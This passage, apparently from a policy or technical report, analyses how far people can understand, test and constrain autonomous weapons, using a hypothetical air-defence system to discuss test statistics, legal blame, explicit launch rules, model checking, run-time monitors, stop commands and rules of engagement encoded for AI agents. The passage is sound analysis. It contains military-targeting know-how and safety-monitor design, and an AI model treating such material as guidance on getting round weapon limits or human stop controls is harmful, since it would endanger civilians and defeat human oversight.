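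Other recent work supports this view. Wood and Rebera stress practical judgment, the ability to notice what matters in a situation that no rule anticipated. A system may correctly identify a lawful target and still miss a reason to spare it. Hepworth and colleagues borrow from mission command, a style of leadership in which commanders set the purpose and the limits and tell subordinates "what not how". Britain's official position, in *The UK's AI Principles*, is also that the level of understanding varies with the role and the system and may consist of a grasp of general characteristics. However, Wood wrote or co-wrote several of these papers, so their agreement is less independent than their number suggests.

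Wood points out several ways the comparison with dogs fails. A dog makes its own mistakes, whereas a fault in networked software can spread to every platform that runs it. Dogs fail through fear or frenzy, while software fails because of programming errors, enemy interference or corrupted training data. A single mistake also indicates a general fault more often in software than in a dog. A handler can see trouble in a dog's posture, but a network gives no comparable sign unless its designers have built one in.

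Two footnotes in the paper limit the claim further. According to one, familiarity may not lead to accurate prediction without some technical knowledge. According to the other, the argument assumes that the weapon is already predictable enough for people to control its effects, and using an "egregiously unpredictable" one would be impermissible. The handler approach therefore applies only after someone has shown that the network is predictable enough, and showing this is a large part of the problem.

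### How much a clean test record proves

Wood writes that the more test conditions an opaque system passes, the more reliable people may consider it. This is right, but the evidence builds up slowly.

Suppose testers fly crewed aircraft past Gatepost and count a failure each time the network labels one as uncrewed. If the chance of failure in each trial is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

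(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n.

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is under 1%. If 2,000 crewed aircraft a year pass within range, a 1% rate would mean 20 wrong labels. The true rate may be far lower, but the testers cannot show that from these trials. To support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000, they would need 300,000 clean trials, which would take 41 years at 20 flights a day. If one trial fails, they need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support even the 1% claim.

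Simulation can supply enough tests, but the bound then applies only to simulated aircraft in simulated weather. Strictly speaking, retraining the network also resets the test count to zero.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose only three of the 300 flights took place in fog. Three flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate in fog of up to 63%, even though the overall figure is 1%. If the base moved Gatepost to another coast, with different birds and different air traffic, the old trials would be weak evidence of how it would perform there.

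Trials are a much weaker guide to a weapon's reliability when an enemy is trying to make it fail. A fault that appears once in 100,000 test flights could appear in most engagements if an opponent learns to trigger it. The ICRC similarly calls these weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, because of hacking, spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with other systems. Kwik and van Engers describe how an opponent who disguises equipment to avoid attack might unwittingly cause the weapon to misclassify a civilian. Medicines are a poor comparison because no one is trying to make them fail.

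Reading a system's decision logic can reveal behavior that trials do not. A programmer who reads Gatepost's range rule knows what it does at every distance, including distances nobody has tested. The programmer must still check the accuracy of the distance measurement, but that is a smaller job.

The network has no such rule, but a tool that shows which parts of an image affect the label might reveal that the network relies partly on the sea behind the object. If all 300 trials took place over water, the network could pass every one and still fail over land. The programmer would then know to test it over land. The tool would not provide a failure rate, and it would be useful only if it described the network accurately, but it could make the next 50 trials more informative than the last 300. Handlers who try to trick the system are searching for similar weaknesses from the outside, which supports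 Wood's proposal better than a long clean record does.

### The case for a ban

The ICRC considers the use of an autonomous weapon "tantamount to blind firing" if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. The argument applies to such weapons an existing rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that people cannot direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. This rule covers all the normal or expected circumstances of a weapon's use, while a separate rule on indiscriminate attacks covers its use on a particular occasion. Kwik and van Engers give the example of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb.

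The ICRC is most concerned about weapons that continue to learn after activation, and about complex swarms whose behaviour people can describe only in probabilities. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, duration, scale and area, requirements for supervision and timely deactivation, and a restriction to situations without civilians. Gatepost has a fixed network, fires only at drones and missiles, and has an operator watching, but the light aircraft and helicopters near its sector would be a serious obstacle to meeting these conditions.

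Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic object more broadly to managing the risk. In their joint review of the 2023 US directive, they note that tests must now provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon is robust, whereas the 2012 text used the stronger word "ensure". The newer phrase appears six times. The directive also says that minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging targets, but they respond that never engaging may be right for some weapons.

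The proposed ban depends on whether a weapon is under meaningful human control and whether it targets people, not on whether it is opaque. A weapon that attacked people according to a short list of written rules, all open to inspection, would still be banned. On this view, even a perfect explanation would not make such a weapon acceptable.

On 12 November 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* that inaction at the coming Geneva conference would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The conference ended without the treaty mandate that campaigners wanted.

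The best argument against a ban based on unpredictability is that every weapon is unpredictable to some degree. Gunners also use probabilities to describe where shells will land, and Kwik and van Engers point out that the law has never required perfect accuracy. A ban therefore needs a threshold, which the ICRC expresses only with the word "sufficiently". Wood and colleagues also argue that whether a system is permissible usually depends more on the circumstances and limits of its use than on the system itself. As a low-risk example, Wood cites the opaque AI pilots that the US research agency DARPA has trained for close combat between fighter jets, where targeting mistakes are much less likely.

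The ICRC's wording also leaves it unclear whether a weapon that people can predict but not explain would be banned. Its summary would ban weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain, but its main recommendation uses "and" instead. In ordinary English, the version with "or" covers weapons for which people can do none of these things, while the version with "and" also covers weapons for which they can do two of the three. If lengthy trials made Gatepost's network predictable but nobody could explain it, its legality might depend on which word the rule used.

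### What disclosure costs, and to whom

Sullivan argues strongly for explainability but also writes that details of how military targeting systems work will "undoubtedly and appropriately" stay classified. These views are consistent because a weapon's workings can be explained to its operators without being disclosed to the public.

Telling operators more increases what an enemy could learn. An enemy who captured Gatepost's display would learn its sector and time window, but those settings expire at 04:00, and the base can change them. A list of objects that the network mislabels would remain useful to an enemy until the developers retrained the network. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for known weaknesses, which are also what an operator most needs to know about on a hazy night. One solution is to give operators a short instruction, such as "In haze, confirm by camera", and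 keep the supporting test data somewhere safer. The instruction could still leak, but without it the operator might trust a label that the developers already knew to be unreliable.

Explanations also take time to read. If Gatepost's operator spent 6 seconds reading one, the margin against the slow drone would shrink from 8 seconds to 2. Operators should therefore get most explanations in training or before activation.

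Predictability also has a drawback, because an enemy who knows how a weapon reacts may be able to manipulate it. Kwik and van Engers note that designers can counter this by adding randomness or letting the system keep learning, but both make the weapon harder for its own side to predict. Gatepost might choose at random which of two drones to engage first and show the choice on the display, but if it varied its limits at random, the operator could no longer recognise when it breached them.

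Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic ask for transparency about the US review process, not about these settings, which the public does not need. They cite a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. When they asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual systems. *Through a Glass, Darkly* describes a similar lack of information about the systems Israel has used to generate targets in Gaza. An enemy would learn almost nothing about where or when a weapon fires from a yearly count of reviews and waivers. It is reasonable to keep operational settings and known weaknesses secret, but that is a poor reason to conceal whether anyone reviewed the weapon.

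### Blame for a fault the operator could not see

Under the handler approach, Wood holds the handler responsible for what the system does, just as a dog's handler is responsible for the dog's mistakes. An identifiable person is then responsible for every use of the weapon. It is harder to say whether that person also deserves blame, because the law generally doesn't punish people for results they could not have known about.

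Kwik and van Engers explain how opacity can make it harder to establish criminal responsibility. The International Criminal Court generally requires the accused to have known that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Some legal systems require only that the person saw a risk and accepted it, but even this standard isn't met if the person was unaware of the risk. In a US case about financial trading, a court found that a trader had intended to manipulate the market with an algorithm, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for that function. If he had asked only for profit and a learning system had found the manipulative strategy by itself, prosecutors would have had much more trouble proving intent. Opacity might protect designers in the same way as users.

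Suppose Gatepost shoots down a light aircraft after labelling it uncrewed. Blame depends on what people knew:

- The operator had an instruction to confirm labels by camera in haze, had time to do so, and didn't. Some blame is fair.
- The operator had no warning of the weakness, and the display showed a confident label and no civilian signal. Blaming the operator would be unfair. Investigators should look instead at any tester who found the weakness and failed to report it, and at the official who accepted 300 clean trials as enough.
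- The commander knew that nobody had tested the network in haze and activated it anyway. Here ignorance is no excuse, since the commander knew about the gap. Wood and Rebera likewise accept that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to have dangerous results.

Telling these cases apart requires both the launch data and a record of the instructions people received. The handler approach is fairest to someone who took part in the system's training, could refuse to use it and had a say in its repair, all of which Wood recommends. An armed force that held handlers responsible without giving them this access and authority would mainly be choosing in advance whom to blame.

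### The questions of fact

How low a failure rate must be is partly a moral and legal judgment. Other parts of the dispute depend on facts:

- Can experienced operators predict a network's errors in conditions they have not met before? If familiarity helps only in familiar conditions, the handler approach is much weaker in war than in training.
- Do explanations of a network's output accurately describe what produced it? If they don't, they may mislead programmers as well as operators.
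- Does an accurate explanation help a person catch a wrong label in the seconds available, or does it mostly increase confidence in the machine?
- Can engineers enforce the important limits without relying on the network's label? The more they can, the less depends on anyone understanding the network.
- How much do failure rates rise between the test range and the battlefield? A large rise would strengthen the case for a ban and make clean test records less valuable.

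## Engineering proofs and demonstrations of visible, enforced limits

Engineers can write a weapon's limits as explicit rules in a separate program and give the neural network a narrower job. The limits then depend less on the network, so people need to understand less about it before relying on the limits. In Gatepost, the network would label each object, and the separate program would combine that label with range, bearing, time and other readings before allowing a launch. A programmer could read every rule in that program, and a tester could try each one.

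### Gatepost's rules as a formula

Eight yes-or-no conditions cover Gatepost's four engagement limits, its three no-engagement conditions and the operator's approval. Seven have a reason code, a short label that the display shows and the event record stores when that condition prevents a launch.

| Symbol | Condition | Must it be true for a launch? | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | The object is within 4 km of the launcher | Yes | RANGE |
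| B | The predicted meeting point is inside the sector, 030° to 090°, by a safe margin | Yes | SECTOR |
| T | The time is between 22:00 and 04:00 | Yes | TIME |
| K | Radar or camera labels the object an uncrewed aircraft or a missile | Yes | TYPE |
| S | The object transmits a friendly or civilian identification signal | No, it must be false | SIGNAL |
| A | Another aircraft, with people aboard, is within 1 km of the interceptor's predicted path | No, it must be false | AIRCRAFT |
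| D | Radar and camera disagree about the object's type | It must be false unless P is true | IDENTITY |
| P | The operator has approved this launch | Only if D is true | None |

As a formula:

launch allowed = R ∧ B ∧ T ∧ K ∧ ¬S ∧ ¬A ∧ (¬D ∨ P)

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". P appears only beside D, so the operator can use the "Approve" button to settle a disagreement between the sensors, but not to extend the range or ignore a civilian signal. A programmer can list all 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no combinations of the eight conditions, of which only three allow a launch.

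Suppose at 01:10 a drone is 3.1 km away on a bearing of 060°, well inside the sector. Both sensors label it an uncrewed aircraft, it transmits no identification signal, and no other aircraft is near. Every condition is met, so the display shows "PERMITTED: within all limits" and a countdown to launch.

If the same drone is still 5 km out, R is false and the display reads "RANGE: 5.0 km, limit 4.0 km". At 30 metres a second, the drone will come within range in about 33 seconds, and the operator can use that time to check the drone's label.

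In another case, an object is 3 km away and inside the sector, but the radar labels it an uncrewed aircraft and the camera labels it a light aircraft with a pilot. D is true and P is false, so Gatepost holds. The display shows "IDENTITY: radar uncrewed, camera crewed. Approve?" and the camera picture. An object flying straight at the launcher at 30 metres a second would take 100 seconds to arrive, which is enough time for the operator to look at the picture. If the operator doesn't answer, Gatepost keeps holding.

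Reason codes can mislead if programmers write them carelessly. Many programming languages stop evaluating a chain of "and" conditions at the first false one. If an object is out of range and also transmits a civilian signal, a program that checks range first would show only RANGE, and the operator might spend the next half-minute expecting a launch. The display should list every condition that fails.

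Gatepost also needs a rule for missing information. If the receiver for identification signals breaks down, Gatepost cannot detect a civilian signal, and a program that checks only for received signals would treat S as false and fire. It is safer to treat "unknown" as an answer that prevents a launch, and to give it its own code so that the operator knows to call a technician.

### Rules that naval crews set

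For decades, crews of US Navy ships with the Aegis combat system have entered if-then rules, called doctrine statements. Each statement specifies features of a radar track, such as its position, speed, altitude and identity, and what the system should do when a track matches. Depending on the setting, the system either recommends an engagement and waits for a person, or engages by itself unless someone stops it. The captain decides which statements are active, and the crew can also inhibit firing with a separate switch. In peacetime, a captain might activate no statements that allow automatic firing, but under attack from fast missiles might activate one that covers only low, fast objects heading for the ship.

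A crew can read such rules, but the rules may interact. If one rule assigns identities to tracks and another engages tracks with a certain identity, each can look sensible alone while together they make the system fire at something nobody meant to include. A display could help by listing the chain of rules, for example "Rule 4 marked this track hostile; rule 9 engages hostile tracks". The long service of these systems is good evidence that trained crews can work with explicit rules, but weaker evidence that the rules match what the crews intend, because navies publish little about near misses.

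### The ethical governor

Gatepost's formula would allow a launch at a hobby drone that had drifted into the sector, because the launch would break no limit and no rule requires the target to be a threat. In the 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a stricter test called the "ethical governor". It is a component between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It is named after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to regulate their speed.

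The governor works with two lists, which an article in Communications of the ACM describes as active prohibitions and human-generated obligations to engage. If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions that an attack would violate and O₁ to Oₙ are the obligations that apply, the rule is:

attack allowed = (¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

The weapon can attack only if no prohibition forbids the attack and at least one obligation requires it. If the list of obligations is empty, the weapon never fires. A further step estimates harm to civilians and buildings, and rejects the attack if the harm is too great relative to the target's importance.

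Arkin's design is also suited to auditing. Each rule has a formal version for the computer, a description for people, a label giving its source (the law of war or the orders for one mission), and a flag that shows whether it is active. Two people must approve any change to a rule that comes from the law of war. When the governor suppresses an attack, it reports which rule caused the suppression.

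Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft whose other software proposed attacking every enemy it recognised. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered at a funeral inside a zone where attacks were permitted. The governor suppressed the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected options that would damage either building and chose one that spared both but might have killed the people in the taxi. The team had made up the damage figures and the table of acceptable harm. These simulations are evidence that the logic applies its rules correctly when its information is correct. They don't provide an error rate, and the taxi result doesn't establish what the law permits.

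The main objection is that the governor depends on accurate recognition. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies situations correctly in wars where fighters may wear no uniform, a distinction that people also find hard. Arkin's team stated that accurate recognition was a major assumption. The design requires the system's certainty about a target to exceed a threshold, which would stop some doubtful attacks. But the recognition software estimates that certainty itself, so a wrong classification would pass if the software rated it as highly certain.

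*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) describes a prototype of a companion component, the responsibility advisor, and discusses operator overrides. An override that stops an attack resembles an emergency button and is easy to justify. An override that permits an attack the governor has suppressed is more troubling, because it removes the protection just when a rule has been triggered. Gatepost's formula doesn't allow that kind of override for range, time or a civilian signal. The drawback is that a faulty transmitter on a hostile drone would protect the drone, and the operator could do nothing about it.

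### Searching every reachable state

Checking 256 combinations tests Gatepost's formula at a single moment. In use, objects appear and vanish, readings change and operators press buttons, and some errors arise only from the order of these events. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property. A model checker does this by searching every state the program can reach, where a state is the values of all the program's variables. It starts from the initial state and follows every possible next step. If a state breaks the property, the checker prints the steps that led there.

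For Gatepost, one property might be that every launch that needs an approval has an approval for that particular object. Suppose the programmers store approvals by track number. A model checker could find this sequence:

1. The radar and camera disagree about object 17, and the operator approves the launch.
2. Object 17 disappears before Gatepost fires.
3. The software gives the number 17 to a new object, and the sensors disagree about that one too.
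4. The old approval is still in memory, so Gatepost fires without asking.

The formula holds at every step, and a tester might never try these events in this order. Deleting the approval when the object disappears fixes the problem.

The difficulty is the number of states. If Gatepost tracks ten objects with eight yes-or-no conditions each, there are 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. Model checkers can avoid examining many of these individually, but engineers still have to simplify.

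*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) simplifies verification by separating decisions from control. Ordinary control software steers the vehicle, while a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, makes the larger choices and can give a reason for each. Another component turns measurements into beliefs, for example by converting a drop in fuel pressure into "thruster broken". A model checker then supplies the agent with every combination of the chosen beliefs, in every order, and examines what the agent does.

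They applied this to software for small satellites that fly in formation. With no faults possible, the checker built 33 states and finished in 10 seconds on a laptop. When any of the three thrusters could break, it built 16,609 states and took an hour and 19 minutes. It proved that, provided planning worked, the satellite would eventually believe either that it was holding its position or that a thruster was broken. Proving a stronger property, that the satellite would recover and reach its position, was feasible only with faults limited to one thruster.

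The search also found errors that the team had missed when testing the software in simulations where a "gremlin" program caused failures, and on physical satellite models in a test facility. Model checking revealed cases in which information changed very quickly, such as a thruster reporting a new fault just after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, and the programmers added plans to handle them. This is probably the strongest reason for a weapon's programmers to use model checking, since a few hundred trials are likely to miss rare sequences of events.

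Its limit is visible in the mathematics. An engineer would like to prove

□ ¬bad,

which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues prove instead

□ **B** ¬bad,

where □ means "at every moment" and **B** means "the agent believes that". They proved, for instance, that a cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes the distance to the car ahead is safe. If the sensor is wrong, the car can accelerate into danger without contradicting the proof. A matching proof for Gatepost would establish that it never launches at an object it believes to have a pilot, and it would remain valid on the night Gatepost shot down a piloted aircraft that the network had labelled uncrewed.

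Such proofs state their assumptions about the world. In another example, Dennis and colleagues proved that a search robot would find a person in rubble if its sensors and motors worked correctly and the person didn't move. An auditor can read these conditions and ask who has tested them, which is better than having them hidden in a simulation. The satellite proofs also assume that there are no corrupted messages or hostile participants, but a weapon's designers would have to account for both.

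Later work applied the method to ethics, with the same reservation. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applied formal verification to a robot that predicts the outcome of each possible action before choosing. One property required that the robot choose to fall into a hole only if every alternative would end with the robot or a human in the hole, or with the human in a collision. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verified that an agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

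*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system that military researchers built around mission orders. It represents missions as flow charts that both commanders and computers can read. The group, based partly at the US Naval Postgraduate School, had worked on these ideas for years, including in sea trials with underwater vehicles. Each task in a chart can end in success, failure or "constraint", which means the vehicle has detected that continuing would breach a rule. Because constraints are separate from failures such as a broken engine, the planner can give them a different response, such as consulting a human commander before using lethal force. An automated check can then establish that no path through the chart ends in a breach.

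Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that this check assumes the vehicle can recognise a looming breach. They also had trouble with missing information. Their logical language assumes that some facts may be unknown, so it sometimes infers the existence of things nobody has listed. The language Dennis and colleagues use treats whatever the agent cannot derive as something it does not believe. A programmer who moved Gatepost's rules from one language to the other could therefore change what happens when the signal receiver fails, even if the rules themselves stayed the same.

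### Monitors that check the limits during use

A large neural network has too many possible inputs to check them all. A run-time monitor avoids this problem by checking what the network's output is about to cause. One well-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs most of the time, but the switch hands control to the simple one while there is still time for it to keep the system safe.

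The standards body ASTM International has turned this idea into an aviation standard, F3269. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, cites the standard's 2021 edition, whose title refers to methods to "safely bound behavior" of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. With this approach, certifiers can examine the monitor, the switch and the backup closely without having to prove that the complex function is always right.

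Engineers often express the monitor's test as h(x) ≥ 0. Here x stands for the system's current state, such as its position and speed, and h is a function they design to be positive when the system is safely inside its limits and zero at the edge. Gatepost's interceptor needs 2 seconds to break off. If d is the distance in metres from the predicted meeting point to the sector line, and v is the target's speed towards that line in metres a second, a suitable function is

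h = d − 2v.

A missile at 300 metres a second needs a margin of 600 metres, as in the earlier example, while a drone at 30 metres a second needs 60. If the meeting point is 500 metres inside the line, h is −100 for the missile and 440 for the drone, so the monitor blocks the first launch and allows the second. Designers should also account for radar error and the time between checks. If the radar can be wrong by 50 metres and the missile travels 30 metres between checks, which happen ten times a second, they should subtract another 80 from h.

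For a vehicle that moves continuously, engineers add a condition on how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive number they choose.

Suppose h is the distance between a patrol drone and a boundary, and α is 0.5 per second. At 200 metres the drone may approach at up to 100 metres a second, and at 20 metres at no more than 10. It has to slow as it gets closer, so it never crosses. The monitor can change the drone's speed just enough to satisfy the condition and otherwise leave the main controller alone. A launch can't be partly adjusted in this way, which is another reason for Gatepost to check before it fires.

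The method works for limits that engineers can measure independently of the network. A clock measures time, radar measures range, and a counter can cap the number of launches. No comparable measurement separates "uncrewed" from "crewed", so the method cannot detect a wrong label.

Recent work has extended monitors to ethical rules for civilian robots. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) turns social, legal and ethical rules into formal models and uses a separate subsystem to keep the robot within them. In simulation and on a real robot, the subsystem enforced the rules with negligible delay. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a check against explicit rules. The estimate could help where no rule fits, but "risk 0.7"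 is a much less useful reason code than "RANGE: 5.0 km, limit 4.0 km".

### A monitor with a service record

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a run-time monitor that fighter aircraft already carry. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When only an immediate pull-up will clear the ground, it takes control, levels the wings and climbs. The US Air Force, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

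Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Combined with the 75% figure, that would mean it can prevent about 74% of F-16 pilot deaths. The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians still servicing the F-16 version in March 2026.

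Some of Auto GCAS's saves are hard to dispute. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under heavy acceleration and survived because the system pulled the F-16 up. A warning would have been useless to an unconscious pilot, just as it would be to an operator with two seconds to stop an interceptor. However, a count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and needless activations, so it is not a success rate.

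If the system keeps taking control of the aircraft during ordinary low passes, the pilot has a reason to switch it off. Air Combat Command, which prepares US Air Force fighter units, therefore requires the system to activate only when a collision would otherwise follow. Gatepost's monitor must also avoid needless interventions. If the safety margin were 2,000 metres for every target, the monitor would block so many legitimate launches that staff at the base would soon want to remove it.

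Auto GCAS also has an easier problem than Gatepost. Terrain is fixed and mapped, no adversary is disguising it, and pulling up is almost always the right response to an imminent crash. Gatepost's safe action is to hold fire, which protects a passing aircraft but may leave the base exposed to a missile. Auto GCAS's record is therefore good evidence that an automatic monitor can enforce a measurable limit faster than a person can, but it offers little support for automatic judgments about what a target is.

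### Stop, hold and loss of the link

Operators need two separate commands that designers sometimes combine. "Hold" prevents new launches but does not affect interceptors already in flight. "Stop" also orders those interceptors to break off. If a crewed aircraft enters the far end of the sector while an interceptor is about to destroy a missile at the near end, the operator probably wants "hold". If the only button also recalled interceptors in flight, the operator would have to choose between protecting the aircraft and protecting the base.

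A stop command should reach the launcher without passing through the network or the main targeting software, since either may have failed. Gatepost should also stay stopped until a person resets it. A programmer might write the property for the model checker as "after the operator presses stop, no launch occurs until reset". The checker would find a violation, because the command takes 1 second to reach the launcher and Gatepost might launch during that second. The property can hold only after the launcher receives the command. The display therefore needs two messages, "Stop sent" and "Stop received", and the event record needs both times.

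If the link between operator and launcher fails, a stop command may never arrive. A regular signal is the usual way to detect this. Gatepost's console might send one every second, and the launcher might treat three missing signals as a lost link. For up to about 3 seconds after the link fails, the operator could press stop and wrongly assume it had worked, so the console should show when the launcher last replied.

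Designers also have to decide what Gatepost does when the link fails. If it holds fire, interference with the link leaves the base undefended. If it continues as before, nobody can stop it. A compromise would be to let it engage only missiles, which fly far faster than any light aircraft, for ten minutes. Commanders should make this choice before activation, and the display should show it alongside the other limits.

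An interceptor in flight can lose contact too. If it starts to break off after 3 seconds without contact and takes 2 more seconds to finish, an interceptor drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 150 metres in that time, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second travels 1,500. A monitor on the ground would need margins that large to guarantee that the interceptor stays within its sector. An onboard monitor avoids this because it can check the interceptor's position without a link. While the link is down, the interceptor still can't receive new information, such as an operator's discovery that the target has a pilot.

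### Rules of engagement as code in hardware

Militaries express many of these limits in rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how units may use force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes turning such orders into reviewed, executable clauses. Its design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), is meant for all kinds of AI agents, including those of businesses and government departments, and one part of the paper covers defence.

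Under AULA, a planner would draft a mission plan in the ordinary military format and pair paragraphs of it with precise rules. Each rule would state a condition, the action it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A legal officer would review the rules, and the approving officer's name would go into the record. A component called the legal interlock would then check each proposed action and return one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate to a person, or forward to a central system. On a physical device, a dedicated chip would apply the most important rules, so a refusal wouldn't depend on the main software or a working link.

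Parts of this design would meet Gatepost's needs. When the interlock escalates, the person receives a specification of one exact action, and approval permits only that action, which would prevent the error with track number 17. The record would show which version of the rules produced each verdict. An unauthorised change to the learned component could end the system's authority to act, so nobody could quietly retrain Gatepost's network after its tests.

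AULA would also load the limits on area, time and target type before launch, and the weapon's authority would end at those limits even without contact. A recall sent while the link was down would take effect only when the link returned. If Gatepost's permission ran until 04:00 and the link failed at 22:05, a commander who changed the orders at 22:10 might have to wait almost six hours for the old ones to expire. Permissions that expired after ten minutes unless renewed would shorten the wait, but the defence would also switch off soon after any break in contact.

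So far, AULA is mostly a design. Its military example is a fictional exercise in which an uncrewed search-and-rescue aircraft operates in the mountains with four rules on its chip. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They acknowledge that their claims to prevent certain failures "by construction" still need a formal specification and a threat model, which states the attacks the system must withstand. They have not yet reported how much delay the interlock adds, a serious gap for a system that may have two seconds to act. Simulations comparing AI agents with and without AULA were under way on a supercomputer but had not yet produced results.

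One option in the design requires separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer before certain kinds of engagement. That could work for a planned strike, but it would be too slow for Gatepost to use against a missile that crosses the system's whole range in 13 seconds.

AULA's layers of protection also need to be independent. Blycha and colleagues note that if safeguards fail independently, the chance that an unlawful act passes all of them is the product of the individual chances. Three checks that each miss one wrong label in ten would together miss one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same label from Gatepost's network, they could fail together and might still miss as many as one in ten. Putting a rule in hardware makes it harder to bypass but doesn't improve the information it relies on.

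Drafting is another weak point, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge. If the paired rule contained the mistyped 100° from the earlier example, the chip would enforce the wrong sector. Reviewers therefore need to see each paragraph and its rule side by side and test them on examples.

Other recent proposals focus more on the format of the rules than on their enforcement. *Policy Cards* (2025) presents a machine-readable file of rules for what an AI agent may do. Its defence example covers an assistant that helps allied forces coordinate drones. The rules forbid the assistant to use force on its own and require it to send target designations to a person and keep a permanent log of overrides. The example is evidence that the format can hold such rules, but another program would still have to enforce them.

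*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model numbered rules for guarding a checkpoint, each with a priority. Under ROE-05, operator instructions cannot override the safety rules, and ROE-10 makes defensive monitoring the default when someone's intent is unclear. The rule numbers would make good reason codes, since an investigator could use them to look up the rule behind each decision. However, one language model makes the decisions and another evaluates them, so both applying the rules and checking the result depend on learned components. An ordinary program could enforce ROE-06, which forbids pursuit beyond the perimeter without authorisation, by comparing positions and looking for a recorded permission. That check would not work for ROE-01, which forbids violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile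 intent, because comparing positions cannot establish intent.

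## Studies of learned components and their explanations

A rule such as "do not engage civilian aircraft" is easy to write, and a separate monitor can enforce it. But if an aircraft transmits no identification signal, Gatepost can apply the rule only if its neural network recognises the aircraft as civilian. The programmers therefore need to find out what the network responds to, and the operator needs to know when to doubt its output.

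### What the code leaves out

The code of a neural network is short and repetitive. It sets up a large number of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is positive. For a unit with two inputs:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, such as the brightness of two pixels, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and b is a constant. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.3, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0, the output is 0.7. Changing the weights to −2 and 1 makes the output 0, although the line of code is the same. Training sets the weights, and an image network may have millions of them. A programmer can print every weight, but no single one stands for "drone" or "cockpit".

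Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* that networks with the same code can differ widely in accuracy. At US Navy and Air Force laboratories, they trained 50 networks to tell ten types of military vehicle apart in radar images. All 50 had the same code and the same simulated training images, but each started from different random weights. On real images taken from about the same height as the simulated ones, accuracy ranged from 70% to 87%. On 114 real images from a steeper angle, it ranged from 11% to 96%. An auditor could not tell the best network from the worst by reading the code, and therefore has to examine the particular trained network that a weapon will carry.

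### High scores with the vehicle removed

Hiding part of an image can help show what a network responds to. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested this on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been a research benchmark for more than 25 years. Networks trained on the complete images identified the vehicle correctly 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained new networks on the narrow frame of ground that remained. These networks were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

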